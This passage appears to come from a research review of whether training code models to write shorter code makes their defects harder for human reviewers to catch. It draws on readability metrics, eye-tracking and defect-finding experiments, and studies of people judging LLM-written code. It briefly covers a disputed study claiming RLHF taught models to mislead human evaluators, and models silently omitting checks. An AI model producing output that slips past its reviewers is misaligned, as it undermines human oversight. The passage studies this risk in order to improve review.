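Buse and Weimer (2010), in *Learning a Metric for Code Readability*, built a statistical model that predicts how readable people will find a piece of code. They asked 120 students to rate 100 short Java snippets from 1 to 5, then looked for features that predicted the average ratings. They used per-line averages and maximums so that snippet length would not matter. Long lines and lines with many identifiers were among the best predictors of a low rating. Identifier length predicted little, and blank lines were a stronger predictor than comments. Functions that the model labelled less readable were also more likely to have needed bug fixes, although this correlation doesn't show that reviewers missed the bugs because the code was hard to read.

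In *A Simpler Model of Software Readability*, Posnett, Hindle and Devanbu (2011) reanalysed the same ratings and found that many of these features did depend on size. But a model that used only line and character counts classified 63% of snippets correctly as more or less readable, compared with 75% for Buse and Weimer's features. Ratings tended to rise with the number of lines but fall with the number of characters.

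Their own model combines the number of lines with two measures of content:

z = 8.87 − 0.033V + 0.40L − 1.5H

L is the number of lines. H is the entropy of the characters, which is higher when a snippet uses many different characters about equally often. V is Halstead volume, N log₂ n, where N is the total number of operators and operands and n is the number of distinct ones. The predicted probability that people will find the snippet readable is 1/(1 + e^−z), which rises with z.

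Shorter code can score higher or lower because line count and volume have opposite signs. Removing a line lowers z by 0.40, and the volume has to fall by about 12 to make up for it. In code with 32 distinct elements, each element adds log₂ 32 = 5 to the volume, so removing a line helps only if it removes at least three elements. A typical line of dead code contains enough elements for its deletion to help, but a blank line contains none, so deleting it always lowers z.

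The invoice function `total_paid` has 32 distinct Python tokens, not counting the comment. If we treat each token as an element, we can estimate roughly which edits the formula scores higher. Folding the statements removes three lines but no tokens, and adds a few new operators. Leaving entropy aside, this lowers z by about 1.35, which cuts the predicted odds of a readable rating by roughly three-quarters. Deleting the guard, which stops the program when an invoice has no status, also removes three lines, but it removes ten tokens too. This raises z by about 0.8 and more than doubles the odds.

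Posnett and colleagues fitted the formula to Java snippets of 4 to 11 lines, so for a 14-line Python function, the direction of a difference in score is more trustworthy than its size. Even the direction is a problem for anyone who wants to use such a model to protect reviewers, because the version that can return the wrong total gets the best score. Renaming `status` to `s` would also barely change the score, because it changes neither the number of elements nor the number of lines, even though programmers in the experiment by Lawrie and colleagues understood code with initials less well.

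These models also don't predict programmers' opinions of machine-written code very well. Sergeyuk and colleagues applied several of them, including the one by Posnett and colleagues, to Java programs written by ChatGPT and found that the models' scores correlated only weakly with programmers' ratings.

### Long code that is easy to read

Some long code takes little effort to read because it repeats itself. Jbara and Feitelson (2014), in *On the Effect of Code Regularity on Comprehension*, gave each of 64 computer science students one of three versions of a function that finds the most frequent digits in a number. The "regular" version handled each digit separately with nearly identical code. Of the other two versions, one sorted the digits and the other counted them in an array. Students explained what their version did, looked for eight bugs in a faulty copy, and then added a feature. The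 table shows the results for the bugs, with the time per line calculated from the averages.

| Version | Lines | Cyclomatic complexity | Minutes spent on bugs | Seconds per line | Bugs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 125 | 32 | 8.9 | 4.3 | 37.5% |
| Sorting | 48 | 11 | 8.7 | 10.9 | 10.5% |
| Array | 29 | 6 | 8.1 | 16.8 | 35.9% |

The regular version was more than four times as long as the array version and had five times its cyclomatic complexity, but students caught about as many bugs in each, in almost the same time. Students given the sorting version caught fewer than a third as many bugs as those given the regular one. They also seemed to lose patience, since they spent 19 minutes on the first task, longer than either of the other groups, but then spent no more time than the others on the bugs.

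The three versions use different methods, so repetition may not be the only cause. In a second experiment, with 39 students and two image-processing programs, students again did better with regular versions. Those who read a regular version first scored an average of 80.6 out of 100 for explaining it, while those who read a shorter, irregular version first averaged 47.8. The time they took did not differ significantly.

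In RECAP's published example, the tool turned four nearly identical `if` blocks into a loop. The loop is shorter and easier to change consistently, but a reader who has understood one of the four blocks may find the other three easier to follow than the more general loop. Code can also be both compact and regular, like the single-line range test in the experiment by Ajami and colleagues, but a count of tokens or lines doesn't measure regularity.

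However, repetition can hide defects. Jbara and Feitelson, in *How programmers read regular code*, tracked the eyes of 20 people, nearly all of them students, as they read the image-processing programs. The regular version of one program had eight repeated segments. Of the time readers spent on these segments, 20% went to the first and 4% to the last. The fitted curves imply that readers spent about 22% less time on each repetition than on the one before in this program, and about 33% less in the other. These figures come from only about ten readers, but several said they had studied the first segments and inferred the rest.

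That is an efficient way to find out what a function does, which was their task. It is riskier in an audit, because a model or a person who copies a block eight times may forget to change something in the last copy. Jbara and Feitelson cite Beller and colleagues' finding that errors are more common in the last of a series of repeated lines or statements. So collapsing repeated code into a loop may take the reader some effort while removing the place where a copying mistake is easiest to miss.

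### A break-even calculation

A simple model shows how much harder shorter code can become before it stops saving time. It is only an illustration, not a result from any experiment. Suppose that

review time = number of tokens × time per token

If training removes a share c of the tokens and raises the time per token by a share r, the new review time is (1 − c)(1 + r) times the old one. It is lower as long as

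r < c / (1 − c)

ShortCoder reduced average output by 18.1%. Review time therefore breaks even when each remaining token takes 22.1% longer to read (0.181 / 0.819). If each token takes 10% longer, the reviewer still saves about 10% of the time, but at 30% the whole review takes about 6% longer.

The result depends heavily on what the 18.1% measures. ShortCoder's reported token counts may include a prompt of about 114 tokens, which the reviewer never sees. If they do, the code itself shrank from about 84 tokens to 48, a cut of 43%, and the reviewer could take up to 75% longer to read each token without losing time overall.

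Applied to the versions of `total_paid`, using Python's own token counts, the model gives the following limits.

| Change to `total_paid` | Tokens removed | Break-even rise in time per token | Likely effect on time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout removed | 0% | 0% | Rises, unless a formatter restores the layout |
| Names shortened | 0% | 0% | Rises |
| Statements folded | 0% | 0% | Depends on the construction |
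| Existing helper called | 19.2% | 23.8% | Depends on whether the reader knows the helper |
| Comment and annotations deleted | 9.6% | 10.6% | Rises if the reader needed them |
| Guard deleted | 19.2% | 23.8% | Little change |

Deleting dead code is the clearest gain, though it isn't in the table because the original function has none. It reduces the number of tokens and has no obvious effect on how long the remaining tokens take to read, so cutting 18.1% of the tokens saves 18.1% of the reading time.

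Shortening names can make code slower to review. In the experiment by Hofmeister and colleagues, single-letter names raised the median time to find a defect by about 18%. Shorter names would have to remove 15% of the tokens to offset that, but they remove none by Python's count, which treats a name of any length as one token. A language model's tokenizer would count fewer tokens if long compound names were shortened, but the reviewer would still have just as many names to keep track of.

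Shorter code can be slower or faster to read, depending on the construction. In the experiment by da Costa and colleagues, students read a condition more slowly without its parentheses, even though it had two fewer tokens, but read a chained assignment faster than its longer equivalent. An average for "compact code" would hide this difference, so a developer would need to know which constructions the tuned model tends to produce.

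Calling existing code moves the reading elsewhere. The earlier example replaced the guard with a call to `require`, which might look like this:

```python
def require(record, field):
    value = record.get(field)
    if value is None:
        raise ValueError("no " + field)
    return value
```

This helper has 30 tokens, and each call to it saves ten. A reviewer who has to open it, and reads every token at the same speed, saves time only from the fourth call onwards. A reviewer who already knows `require` saves time from the first. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites findings by Thongtanunam and colleagues that many developers review modules they have never written code for, and that modules with more such reviewers have more defects after release. These reviewers have to spend time reading the helper.

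### Faster reviews and better reviews

Time per token isn't a fixed property of the code, though the calculation treats it as one. Rahman and colleagues cite eye-tracking research in which reviewers spent longer on rare and long tokens, while other work found that developers looked mainly at function calls. In regular code, each repetition of the same kind of line takes less time to read than the last. So a training method that removes 18.1% of the tokens may not reduce the work by the same share. If most of the deleted tokens are boilerplate that reviewers skim, the average time per remaining token goes up even though none of them has become harder to read. Researchers should therefore measure total review time and use time per token only as a clue to how reviewers spend it.

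Reviewers may also run out of time before they reach the end of a patch. Suppose a reviewer has five minutes for a patch of 1,000 tokens and reads a token every 0.4 seconds. They get through 750 tokens, or 75% of the patch. If training cuts the patch to 819 tokens but slows reading by 10%, they get through about 680, or 83% of the shorter patch. They may still have read less of the important code. If the deleted tokens were a stray test script at the end, the reviewer would not have reached it in the original patch, and would have read 750 of the 819 tokens that mattered instead of 680.

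Reviewers can also spend slightly less time on shorter code and miss more of its bugs. In Jbara and Feitelson's first experiment, students spent 8.9 minutes looking for bugs in the regular version of a function, which had 125 lines, and 8.7 minutes on the sorting version, which had 48. The share of bugs they caught fell from 37.5% in the regular version to 10.5% in the sorting version.

Shorter patches could still improve other reviews by saving reviewers time. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes a study in which 54% to 56% of reviews missed bugs and longer review queues were associated with more defects. A team might miss fewer defects overall if it used the saved time to shorten its queue rather than to merge more code. Teams with long queues probably differ in other ways too, so the correlation doesn't show how much a shorter queue would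 help.

The calculation also doesn't distinguish harmful deletions from useful ones. Deleting the guard from `total_paid` removes 19.2% of the tokens and leaves the rest as easy to read as before, so it scores the same as deleting an equal amount of dead code.

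## Finding defects in review

The argument's third premise is that whatever slows or misleads people in reading experiments also makes auditors miss more defects. This premise needs separate evidence, because participants in most of those experiments did not have to decide whether to accept a piece of code.

### How an audit differs from a reading test

*Evaluating Code Readability and Legibility* (Oliveira, Bruno and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 54 papers that tested how easily people read code. In 83% of them, participants were scored on correctness, for example in predicting a program's output, answering questions about its behaviour or recalling parts of it. Someone could do well on all these tasks and still be poor at auditing code.

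A reader can predict an output from the code and the input alone, but an auditor also needs to know what the code is supposed to do. That information is often elsewhere, in a bug report, a comment or somebody's memory. For example, the version of `total_paid` without its guard is correct if the accounting department wants to ignore invoices with no status, but a reviewer can't tell from the function whether it does.

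Auditors must also notice missing lines, which are harder to catch than wrong ones because auditors will notice that a line is missing only if they already expect it.

People in defect-finding experiments usually know that the code contains a defect. The C# developers whom Hofmeister and colleagues timed were told to find one, so they had a reason to keep looking. Reviewers at work don't know whether a change contains a defect, so after five minutes of finding nothing they may reasonably conclude that there isn't one.

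Reviewers can also stop reading whenever they like, but stopping early can delay finding a defect. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* describes an eye-tracking experiment by Uwano and a replication by Sharif, Falcone and Maletic. In both, people who spent longer on an initial read through the whole code found the defect sooner. This favours short code, which takes less time to read in full.

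### Measuring an audit

Suppose reviewers accept or reject each change in a set, and someone else knows which are defective. The detection rate is the share of defective changes the reviewers reject, and the defective changes they accept are missed defects. The false alarm rate is the share of correct changes they reject. Some experiments count individual defects instead, so a reviewer who finds two of the four defects in a change has a detection rate of 50%. Confidence is how sure reviewers say they are of a verdict, and it is useful only if it tends to be higher when they are right.

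In the verifiability formula from Wang and colleagues, V = E[A(s, y*)], A can simply be 1 when a person's verdict s matches the correct verdict y* and 0 when it doesn't. The formula then becomes

V = pd + (1 − p)(1 − f)

where p is the share of changes that are defective, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate.

None of these measures includes time. *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019) therefore separates a review's effectiveness, the share of defects found, from its efficiency, the number found per hour. One can rise while the other falls. In this invented example, a team reviews 100 changes, 20 of them defective, first in a longer form and then in a shorter one.

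| Measure | Longer code | Shorter code |
|---|---|---|
| Total review time | 10 hours | 6 hours |
| Defective changes rejected | 12 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Correct changes rejected | 8 of 80 | 4 of 80 |
| Detection rate | 60% | 45% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 5% |
| Defective changes caught per hour | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Verifiability | 0.84 | 0.85 |

With the shorter code, the reviewers finish four hours sooner, catch more defective changes per hour and reach the right verdict slightly more often. But they let through 11 defective changes instead of eight. Verifiability rises because they raise four fewer false alarms and miss only three more defective changes, and the formula counts both mistakes equally. A false alarm often leads to no more than a conversation with the change's author, whereas a missed defect can do far more harm, so many teams would be worse off with the shorter code.

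### Time, memory and the order of changes

Baum and colleagues found something similar in an experiment with 50 developers, 46 of them professionals. Each developer reviewed one small change and two large ones to the Java code of a text editor. The researchers had planted most of the defects, and they varied which large change came first, so differences in the code were not the cause. On the first large change, participants spent an average of 30 minutes and found 3.7 defects. On the second, they spent 21 minutes and found 3.0. They found defects at a faster rate the second time but missed more, probably because they were tired or wanted to finish.

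Review time was also the best predictor of how many defects a participant found. Each additional ten minutes was associated with about 0.7 more defects found. The extra time may not be the cause, since diligent people may both take longer and look harder. But the association is a problem for the third premise, because reviewers who take extra time over difficult code may not miss any defects.

The researchers also tested the working memory of 45 participants by asking them to remember letters while doing arithmetic. People with higher scores tended to find more "delocalised" defects (the correlation was 0.24). These defects are impossible or much harder to spot without combining information from several places. One was a call that passed its arguments in the wrong order, which looked fine until the reader compared it with the function's definition. For all other defects, the correlation with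 working memory was almost zero.

This result matters when a model shortens code by calling existing functions. A reviewer could see a faulty guard in the original `total_paid`. If `total_paid` calls `require` instead, the same fault is in another function and perhaps another file, so a local defect has become a delocalised one. Single-letter names might also make delocalised defects harder to find, because the reader has to remember what each letter stands for while moving between places, but Baum and colleagues did not test the effect of names.

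Participants found 59% of the defects in the small change and 35% of those in the large ones. The gap was wider for swapped arguments. Participants noticed these 76% of the time in the small change, but noticed one such swap in a large change only 36% of the time when they reviewed that change first. These results agree with the evidence on patch size, though the small change was a different piece of work, not a shorter version of a large one.

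The experiment was inconclusive about whether the order of the code affects how quickly reviewers find defects. Participants found a median of 10.1 defects per hour when related parts of a change appeared together and 7.0 when the order was worse. Results varied so much between people that the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26), and fewer people finished the experiment than the researchers had planned.

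### Defects that reviewers aren't looking for

Two experiments on security flaws come closer to an ordinary audit, because the participants didn't know what the researchers had planted. In the first, *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues gave 146 people, most of them software developers, a Java change of about 140 lines that managed employees' holidays. The change had two versions, and both failed to check something a user had entered.

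In one version, the code inserted the user's text directly into a database query. This allows an attack called SQL injection, in which a user types text that alters the query. The flaw is famous and has a recognisable appearance. In the other version, the code accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could benefit by entering a negative one. The following Python function has the same kind of flaw:

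```python
def book_leave(employee, days):
    if days > employee["days_left"]:
        raise ValueError("not enough leave")

    employee["days_left"] -= days
```

An employee who books −5 days gains five days of leave because the booking function doesn't check for numbers below one. Every line in the function does something sensible, and it contains another check.

Of the 80 people who reviewed the database version, 52 found the flaw, compared with only 14 of the 66 who reviewed the version with the unchecked number. General carelessness doesn't explain the difference, because 37 of the 66 people in the second group found an ordinary bug that was in both versions, compared with 39 of the 80 in the first.

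The researchers then told participants that the change contained a vulnerability and invited those who had missed it to look again. Thirteen of the 28 who had missed the database flaw now found it, but only seven of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number did. Eight people said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability, so finding one defect can apparently lead a reviewer to stop looking for another.

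The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a missing line, because the two flaws differ in familiarity as well as visibility. Many participants said they recognised SQL injection from experience. The experiment does show that reviewers can overlook a missing check at a very high rate in code that is otherwise easy to follow.

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when reviewers know from the start what to look for. They gave 150 people a 160-line Java change for registering users on a website. The code wrote passwords to an error log and used MD5, an outdated method of scrambling passwords. Some participants received no special instructions, and others learned that the researchers were interested in security. The table shows the results of both experiments. For the 2021 experiment, the last column includes everyone who found the flaw before or after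 the warning, while for the 2022 experiment it covers a separate group.

| Flaw | Experiment | Found without a prompt | Found with a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's text placed in a database query | 2021 | 52 of 80 (65%) | 65 of 80 (81%) |
| Number not checked | 2021 | 14 of 66 (21%) | 21 of 66 (32%) |
| Password written to a log | 2022 | 1 of 33 (3%) | 19 of 41 (46%) |
| Outdated scrambling method | 2022 | 7 of 33 (21%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |

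Reviewers can miss a flaw that is in plain sight. Only one person in 33 noticed the logged password without being prompted, and that person worked at a bank that regularly sent out warnings about logging sensitive data. Far more people noticed it in the same code when they were given a simple instruction. People who also received a security checklist did no better than those given only the instruction, even when every item on the checklist was relevant to the change.

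What reviewers expect to find therefore affects an audit at least as much as how readable the code is. Reading experiments control for this by giving every participant the same question, so they can't measure how often a reviewer would think to ask it.

### Judging what a model wrote

The people in those experiments reviewed code by human authors. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) tested how well people judge a model's output. An assertion is a line of code that stops a program with an error if a stated condition is false. The study paired each of 26 short Python functions with one correct and one incorrect assertion about its result, both written by older OpenAI models. The researchers showed 86 programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, a selection of these pairs and asked whether each assertion correctly described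 what the function did.

The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which in an audit would be a detection rate of 49% and a false alarm rate of 26%. If 10% of the assertions were wrong before review, about 7% of the accepted ones would still be wrong.

The programmers were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong, averaging about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, and those with more experience were no more accurate. Time was a better indicator of mistakes. Programmers who correctly rejected a wrong assertion took an average of 123 seconds, while those who accepted one took 97. Mistakes also tended to be quick among the students who saw misleading names in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues.

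The assertion that fooled the most people was a single dense expression. It concerned a function that returns the values two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. In a slightly simplified form, it was:

```python
assert result == sorted(x for x in a if x in b)
```

This looks like a direct translation of the description, but it keeps duplicates from the first list. If `a` is `[1, 1, 2]` and `b` is `[1, 4]`, the function correctly returns `[1]`, but the assertion wrongly requires `[1, 1]`. Only 10% of the programmers who saw the assertion rejected it, though this figure is rough because each assertion had only about 14 answers on average. The expression is typical of the compact Python that ShortCoder's rules encourage. But compactness alone doesn't explain the overall gap between correct and incorrect assertions, because the researchers found that differences in cyclomatic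 complexity did not account for it.

Programmers did much better when they could compare the assertion with a written description, condition by condition. One incorrect assertion left out a requirement that all the inputs be whole numbers, and 75% of the programmers who saw it rejected it. In a follow-up, ten people explained their reasoning aloud, and some noticed immediately that the requirement was missing. So people can detect an omission if they have a list of what should be there.

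Some of the assertions came with an explanatory comment, but on average the comments did not make the programmers more accurate. The programmers were less accurate with incomplete comments, which mentioned only some of the conditions, than with complete ones. They judged 54% of the assertions correctly with an incomplete comment and 63% with no comment, though the difference between these two figures may be due to chance. They were also more confident with an incomplete comment than with none. A model trained to write shorter code could therefore do more harm by removing half of a comment than by deleting all of it.

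Assertions are much smaller than the changes people normally review. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct, had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, or had a silent defect that the checks didn't catch. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it. Deleting the guard from `total_paid` creates a silent defect unless a test includes an invoice with no status.

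Professionals say they are more careful with AI-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, and 61% said they required more evidence to approve an AI's pull request than a person's. If they still had doubts, 44% said they would block an AI's pull request, compared with 19% for a person's. They also said they were more likely to reimplement part of an AI's work when verifying complicated logic. This could help them find defects, because a reviewer who writes the function independently may include a check that the model left out.

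The survey records what people say they do, but it also summarises an experiment by Singh and colleagues. In the experiment, 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions to code labelled as written by a human or by an AI. The label had no clear effect on their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

This is the most direct support for the third premise, because it suggests that people who struggle to follow a change tend to let it through instead of rejecting it. But shorter code can be more or less complex, since shortening can remove branches or pack them into a harder expression, and none of these experiments compared long and short forms of the same code. Jbara and Feitelson counted the bugs that students found in versions of different lengths, but the versions also used different methods, and students did about as well on the shortest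 as on the longest.

Rejecting code also takes more work than accepting it, because the reviewer has to explain the problem or fix it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions for labelling data and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. A code reviewer with a vague doubt about a dense expression faces a similar choice, although the experiment didn't involve programming.

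Researchers have also asked whether training can make a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. A 2024 study reported that people accepted more wrong programs from a model after it was trained on human feedback. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll concluded that bugs in the training may explain much of the evidence. They also corrected and reran one of the study's other experiments, and did not reproduce the result.

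### Which kinds of shortening should matter most

Extra time went with better detection in the studies by Baum and colleagues and by Kaufman and Murali, so the third premise holds better for code that misleads reviewers than for code that only slows them down. Single-letter names should therefore harm an audit less than the reading experiments suggest, as long as reviewers have time. In Lawrie and colleagues' experiment, people who read initials understood less but were also less confident, which gave them some warning. The risk increases near the end of a long queue, when a reviewer who can't work out what `s` means may approve the change anyway. Removing layout should do even less harm where a formatter can restore it.

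A reviewer who meets an unfamiliar trick in a folded statement, such as `-~n*2`, will probably stop and look it up. Folded statements that look familiar but are subtly wrong are more dangerous, because reviewers are more likely to approve them quickly. Examples are `limit or 10`, when zero is a valid limit, and the assertion that kept duplicates.

Deleting a comment that states what the code is meant to do should also matter more in an audit than in a comprehension test, because comparing the code with a written description helped programmers notice a missing condition.

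Deleted checks are likely to affect auditing most, because they add defects and leave nothing in the code for reviewers to notice. In a 2021 experiment by Braz and colleagues, 79% of reviewers at first missed that the code didn't check a number, and 68% still hadn't noticed after a warning.

Omitted checks could do more harm than reduced readability. Suppose a model puts ten ordinary defects into every 100 changes and reviewers catch half of them, so five get through. If brevity training made the code harder to read and cut the detection rate to 45%, 5.5 would get through. If training instead left readability unchanged but caused the model to omit two necessary checks per 100 changes, and reviewers caught 21% of those omissions, about 6.6 defects would get through in total. That increase is about three times as large as the one from reduced readability, and an experiment on reading speed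 would not detect it.

A missing check is also more dangerous if the reviewer never sees a version of the code that contains it. If a model removes a check from existing code, a review tool normally shows the old and new versions side by side, so the reviewer can see the deleted lines and ask why they were removed. If the model writes a new function without the check, there is no earlier version to compare it with. The same is true if a tool such as RECAP removes a new check from a patch before review, because the reviewer sees only the trimmed patch.

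In those cases, the reviewer has to get the missing requirement from somewhere else. A sentence in the task description, such as "stop if an invoice has no status", would give the reviewer something to check the code against. A test with such an invoice would help more, because it would turn the silent defect into a visible failure, which participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues rarely had trouble identifying.

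## Where reading experiments fail to transfer to model-written code

None of the experiments on names, comments or syntax used code from a model trained for brevity, so applying their results to such a model is a prediction. The experiments differ from an audit in what they measure, what code they use and how that code became short. Some of these differences would cause an overestimate of how many defects reviewers miss, and others an underestimate.

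### Feeling that code is clear

Programmers often believe they have understood code when they haven't. Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues (2019), in *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*, tested 63 students and professional developers on 50 Java methods from popular open-source projects. Each person read up to eight methods and could open related code or search the web. Anyone who clicked "I understood the method" then had to answer three questions about it without seeing it, such as what an abbreviation stood for, what a called method did, or why the code used a certain external library.

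*Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction* (De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro, 2025) breaks down 440 of these readings. Participants said they had understood the method in 304 cases. They answered all three questions correctly in only 77 of those, about a quarter, and got at most one right in 89. These figures probably exaggerate how often a reviewer would be wrong, because a reviewer can look back at the code and may not need to know what "CMS" stands for. But they show that a reader's claim to have understood code is weak evidence that they did.

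Short code can make the problem worse. Scalabrino and colleagues give the example of four lines that fetch a website's cookies and attach them to a request. Most people would call the lines readable because they are concise and the names are clear, but a reader who has never used the cookie library doesn't know whether `getCookie(url)` can return nothing or cause an error. Ratings, such as those of ShortCoder's four volunteers, would therefore tend to understate the harm from calls to unfamiliar code. Ratings can also make short code seem harder to read than it is, as when programmers preferred nested conditions to a one-line range test, even though they read the one-line test more accurately.

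Reading time is also a doubtful substitute for accuracy, since slow readers may still be right. Every comprehension study from before 2000 that Wyrich and colleagues found measured correctness, but only 65.6% of those from 2010 to 2019 did. Predicting reviewers' errors from reading time alone would overestimate them for code that makes people careful and underestimate them for code that misleads people.

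Combining time and accuracy in one score doesn't solve this. Scalabrino and colleagues define such a score as

TAU = AU × (1 − t / t_max)

where AU is the share of questions answered correctly, t is the reading time and t_max is the longest time anyone took on that method. Suppose the longest time was 600 seconds. A reader who spends 300 seconds and answers everything correctly scores 0.5, while one who spends 60 seconds and gets two of three questions right scores 0.6. That ranking may suit a study of effort, but most teams would want the first person to review their code.

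### Automatic measures

Scalabrino and colleagues tested 121 metrics and found that none correlated significantly with whether people said they understood a method or with how well they answered questions about it. The metrics included line counts, cyclomatic complexity and several readability scores; 105 described the code, 11 its documentation and five the developer. So someone who trains a model for brevity probably can't rely on one of these metrics to check its output instead of recruiting readers.

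Combinations of metrics do slightly better. Scalabrino and colleagues report that Trockman and colleagues reanalysed an earlier version of the data with LASSO regression, which discards weak predictors, and obtained a model that could to some extent separate understandable code from the rest. Scalabrino and colleagues then built combined models on the larger dataset and judged them still too inaccurate for practical use. De Silva and colleagues repeated the exercise with 1,925 classifiers and added readability ratings for another 100 snippets. Fewer than half of the classifiers beat a simple baseline, such as always guessing the most common answer.

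Shortening could still be harmful despite this failure. The 50 methods differed in purpose, libraries and difficulty, and only about nine people read each one. Those differences could easily obscure an effect of shorter names that might show up when people read two versions of the same method.

De Silva and colleagues had more success predicting which of two snippets people would find easier. Averaged by type of model and measure, the improvement over the baseline reached 137.8% for pairs and 33.4% for single snippets. Comparing two snippets is closer to what a developer needs when choosing between a long and a short version, but they paired different methods rather than versions of the same method. Each of Scalabrino and colleagues' 50 methods appeared in 99 of the 2,500 pairs. Unless De Silva and colleagues kept the test methods out of the training pairs, some of the improvement could come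 from testing the classifier on methods it was trained on.

Cognitive Complexity, a metric that counts branches and loops and adds a penalty for nesting, has better support. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code* (2020) pooled about 24,000 evaluations of 427 snippets and found that the metric correlated with comprehension time and subjective ratings. Neither measures whether the reader was right. Deleting the guard from `total_paid` lowers its Cognitive Complexity from 5 to 3, so a developer relying on this metric would see an improvement.

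Results for metrics can also depend on who reads the code. *A Replicated Study on Factors Affecting Software Understandability* repeated an experiment using the same code, but with bachelor's students instead of master's students and in a different country. The replication did not confirm the code characteristics that had seemed to affect understanding in the original study.

Readability models also have difficulty with machine-written code. Four well-known models had each classified about 81% to 85% of snippets correctly on the data their designers used. On ChatGPT's programs, Sergeyuk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the models' ratings and those of the majority of programmers. The correlation was 0.325 for the best model and 0.033, −0.036 and −0.038 for the others, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

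The programmers' judgments partly explain this result. Their agreement with each other was only 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the models had inconsistent judgments to match. The majority also found 93 programs readable and only 16 unreadable, which left few unreadable programs to test the models on. Still, a developer who used one of the weaker models as a training reward would have little reason to expect the training to produce more readable code.

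A language model can act as the judge instead. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, found a correlation of 0.69 between the best such judge and human scores for generated code. A conventional measure of text similarity, which uses no knowledge of programming, reached 0.65. When the judges chose the better of two answers, swapping the order of the answers often changed their choices. The human scores were also ratings of quality, so a judge that matched them perfectly would repeat the raters' oversights.

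### Small programs and planted defects

The mapping study by Wyrich and colleagues shows how much a typical comprehension experiment differs from a code review. It covers research only through 2019, so it omits later work such as the security experiments by Braz and colleagues.

| Feature | Figure |
|---|---|
| Median number of participants | 34 |
| Studies with only students | 53.7% |
| Studies with only professionals | 9.5% |
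| Experiments that varied one factor at a time | 71 of 94 |
| Studies that asked people to find a bug | 7 of 95 |
| Studies that asked people to fix a bug | 3 of 95 |
| Studies that asked people to judge whether code was correct | 1 of 95 |
| Studies that used code from companies' private projects | 3 of 95 |

With 34 participants, an experiment can easily miss a difference that would matter to a team. Suppose half review a long version of a defective change and half a short one, and the true detection rates are 60% and 45%. The 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 33 percentage points, more than twice the difference. Giving each person several snippets, as many experiments do, helps, but "no significant effect" in a study of this size is still weak evidence that there is no difference.

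Experiments on students probably overstate how much compact syntax would trouble professionals, because beginners often don't know the rules behind it. The same experiments may understate the value of descriptive names, since Schankin and colleagues' data hint that experienced developers gain more from them.

The amount of code also matters. Some researchers used only snippets of 3 to 24 lines, while others aimed for 50 to 100. Nineteen of the studies chose code that needed no outside context. This makes an experiment easier to control, but it leaves out the effort of looking up the functions that the code calls. Such experiments would make shortening code by calling functions defined elsewhere look safer than it is in a large project.

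It is harder to judge how the results for short names would change in larger programs. A reader can remember what three single letters mean in a 15-line function, but not what 40 of them mean across several files. But Scanniello and colleagues found no effect of abbreviations in whole programs. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* notes that experiments on bug fixing often skip the search for the relevant code. It cites a proposal by Sjøberg and colleagues to hire professionals for days or months, so that they can build knowledge of a system as they would at work.

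Most experiments also change one thing at a time, while a model trained to save characters may shorten names, delete comments and fold statements in the same function. The combined effect can be worse than the separate ones. Suppose a function has the comment `# Amounts are in euros.` and a variable called `total_eur`. A reader who loses either one can still learn the currency from the other. Two experiments that each removed one might find no harm, but a model that removed both would leave the reader with no way to tell the currency. An experiment that varied both at once could detect this. Tenny varied comments and procedures together in 1985, but only 23 of the 94 experiments in the mapping study used such a design.

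A further problem is that the code around a planted defect can help readers find it. Researchers usually plant a defect by breaking one line of working code, so the names and comments around that line still describe the correct behaviour. *Considerations and Pitfalls* describes a class in which the planted error was a call to a function that put a letter in lower case when the code should have capitalised it. The class had no other use for the lower-case function, and nothing called the function that capitalised letters, so an attentive reader could have guessed what was wrong.

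When a model misunderstands a request, its code, comments, and tests may all be consistent with the mistake, without the mismatch that a planted defect leaves. For example, if it wrongly concludes that `total_paid` should ignore invoices with no status, it may add the comment `# Skip invoices without a status` and write a test that expects them to be skipped. Experiments with planted defects would therefore overstate how many of these errors reviewers catch in code of any length. They would also overstate the harm from shortening names, because a descriptive name that repeats the model's misunderstanding doesn't help the reviewer find it.

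### Code with a different author

Machine-written code seems to be about as readable as human-written code, but for different reasons. In *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) gave 2,735 Python tasks to five models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.6, and scored the results with their own readability model. The machine-written code scored slightly higher than human-written code on functions from open-source projects and about the same on programming puzzles. The scoring model had classified at most 77.5% of its development snippets correctly, so differences this small are weak evidence that either kind of code is more readable.

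The researchers then examined 1,000 pairs of programs by hand. Each pair contained a human's solution and the solution with the highest readability score from the five models. Two researchers looked for problems in the lower-scoring program, which was the human's in 733 pairs and the model's in 267. Ye and colleagues did not test brevity training, so the last column gives the change it would probably cause.

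| Problem | Human-written (733) | Model-written (267) | Likely effect of brevity training |
|---|---|---|---|
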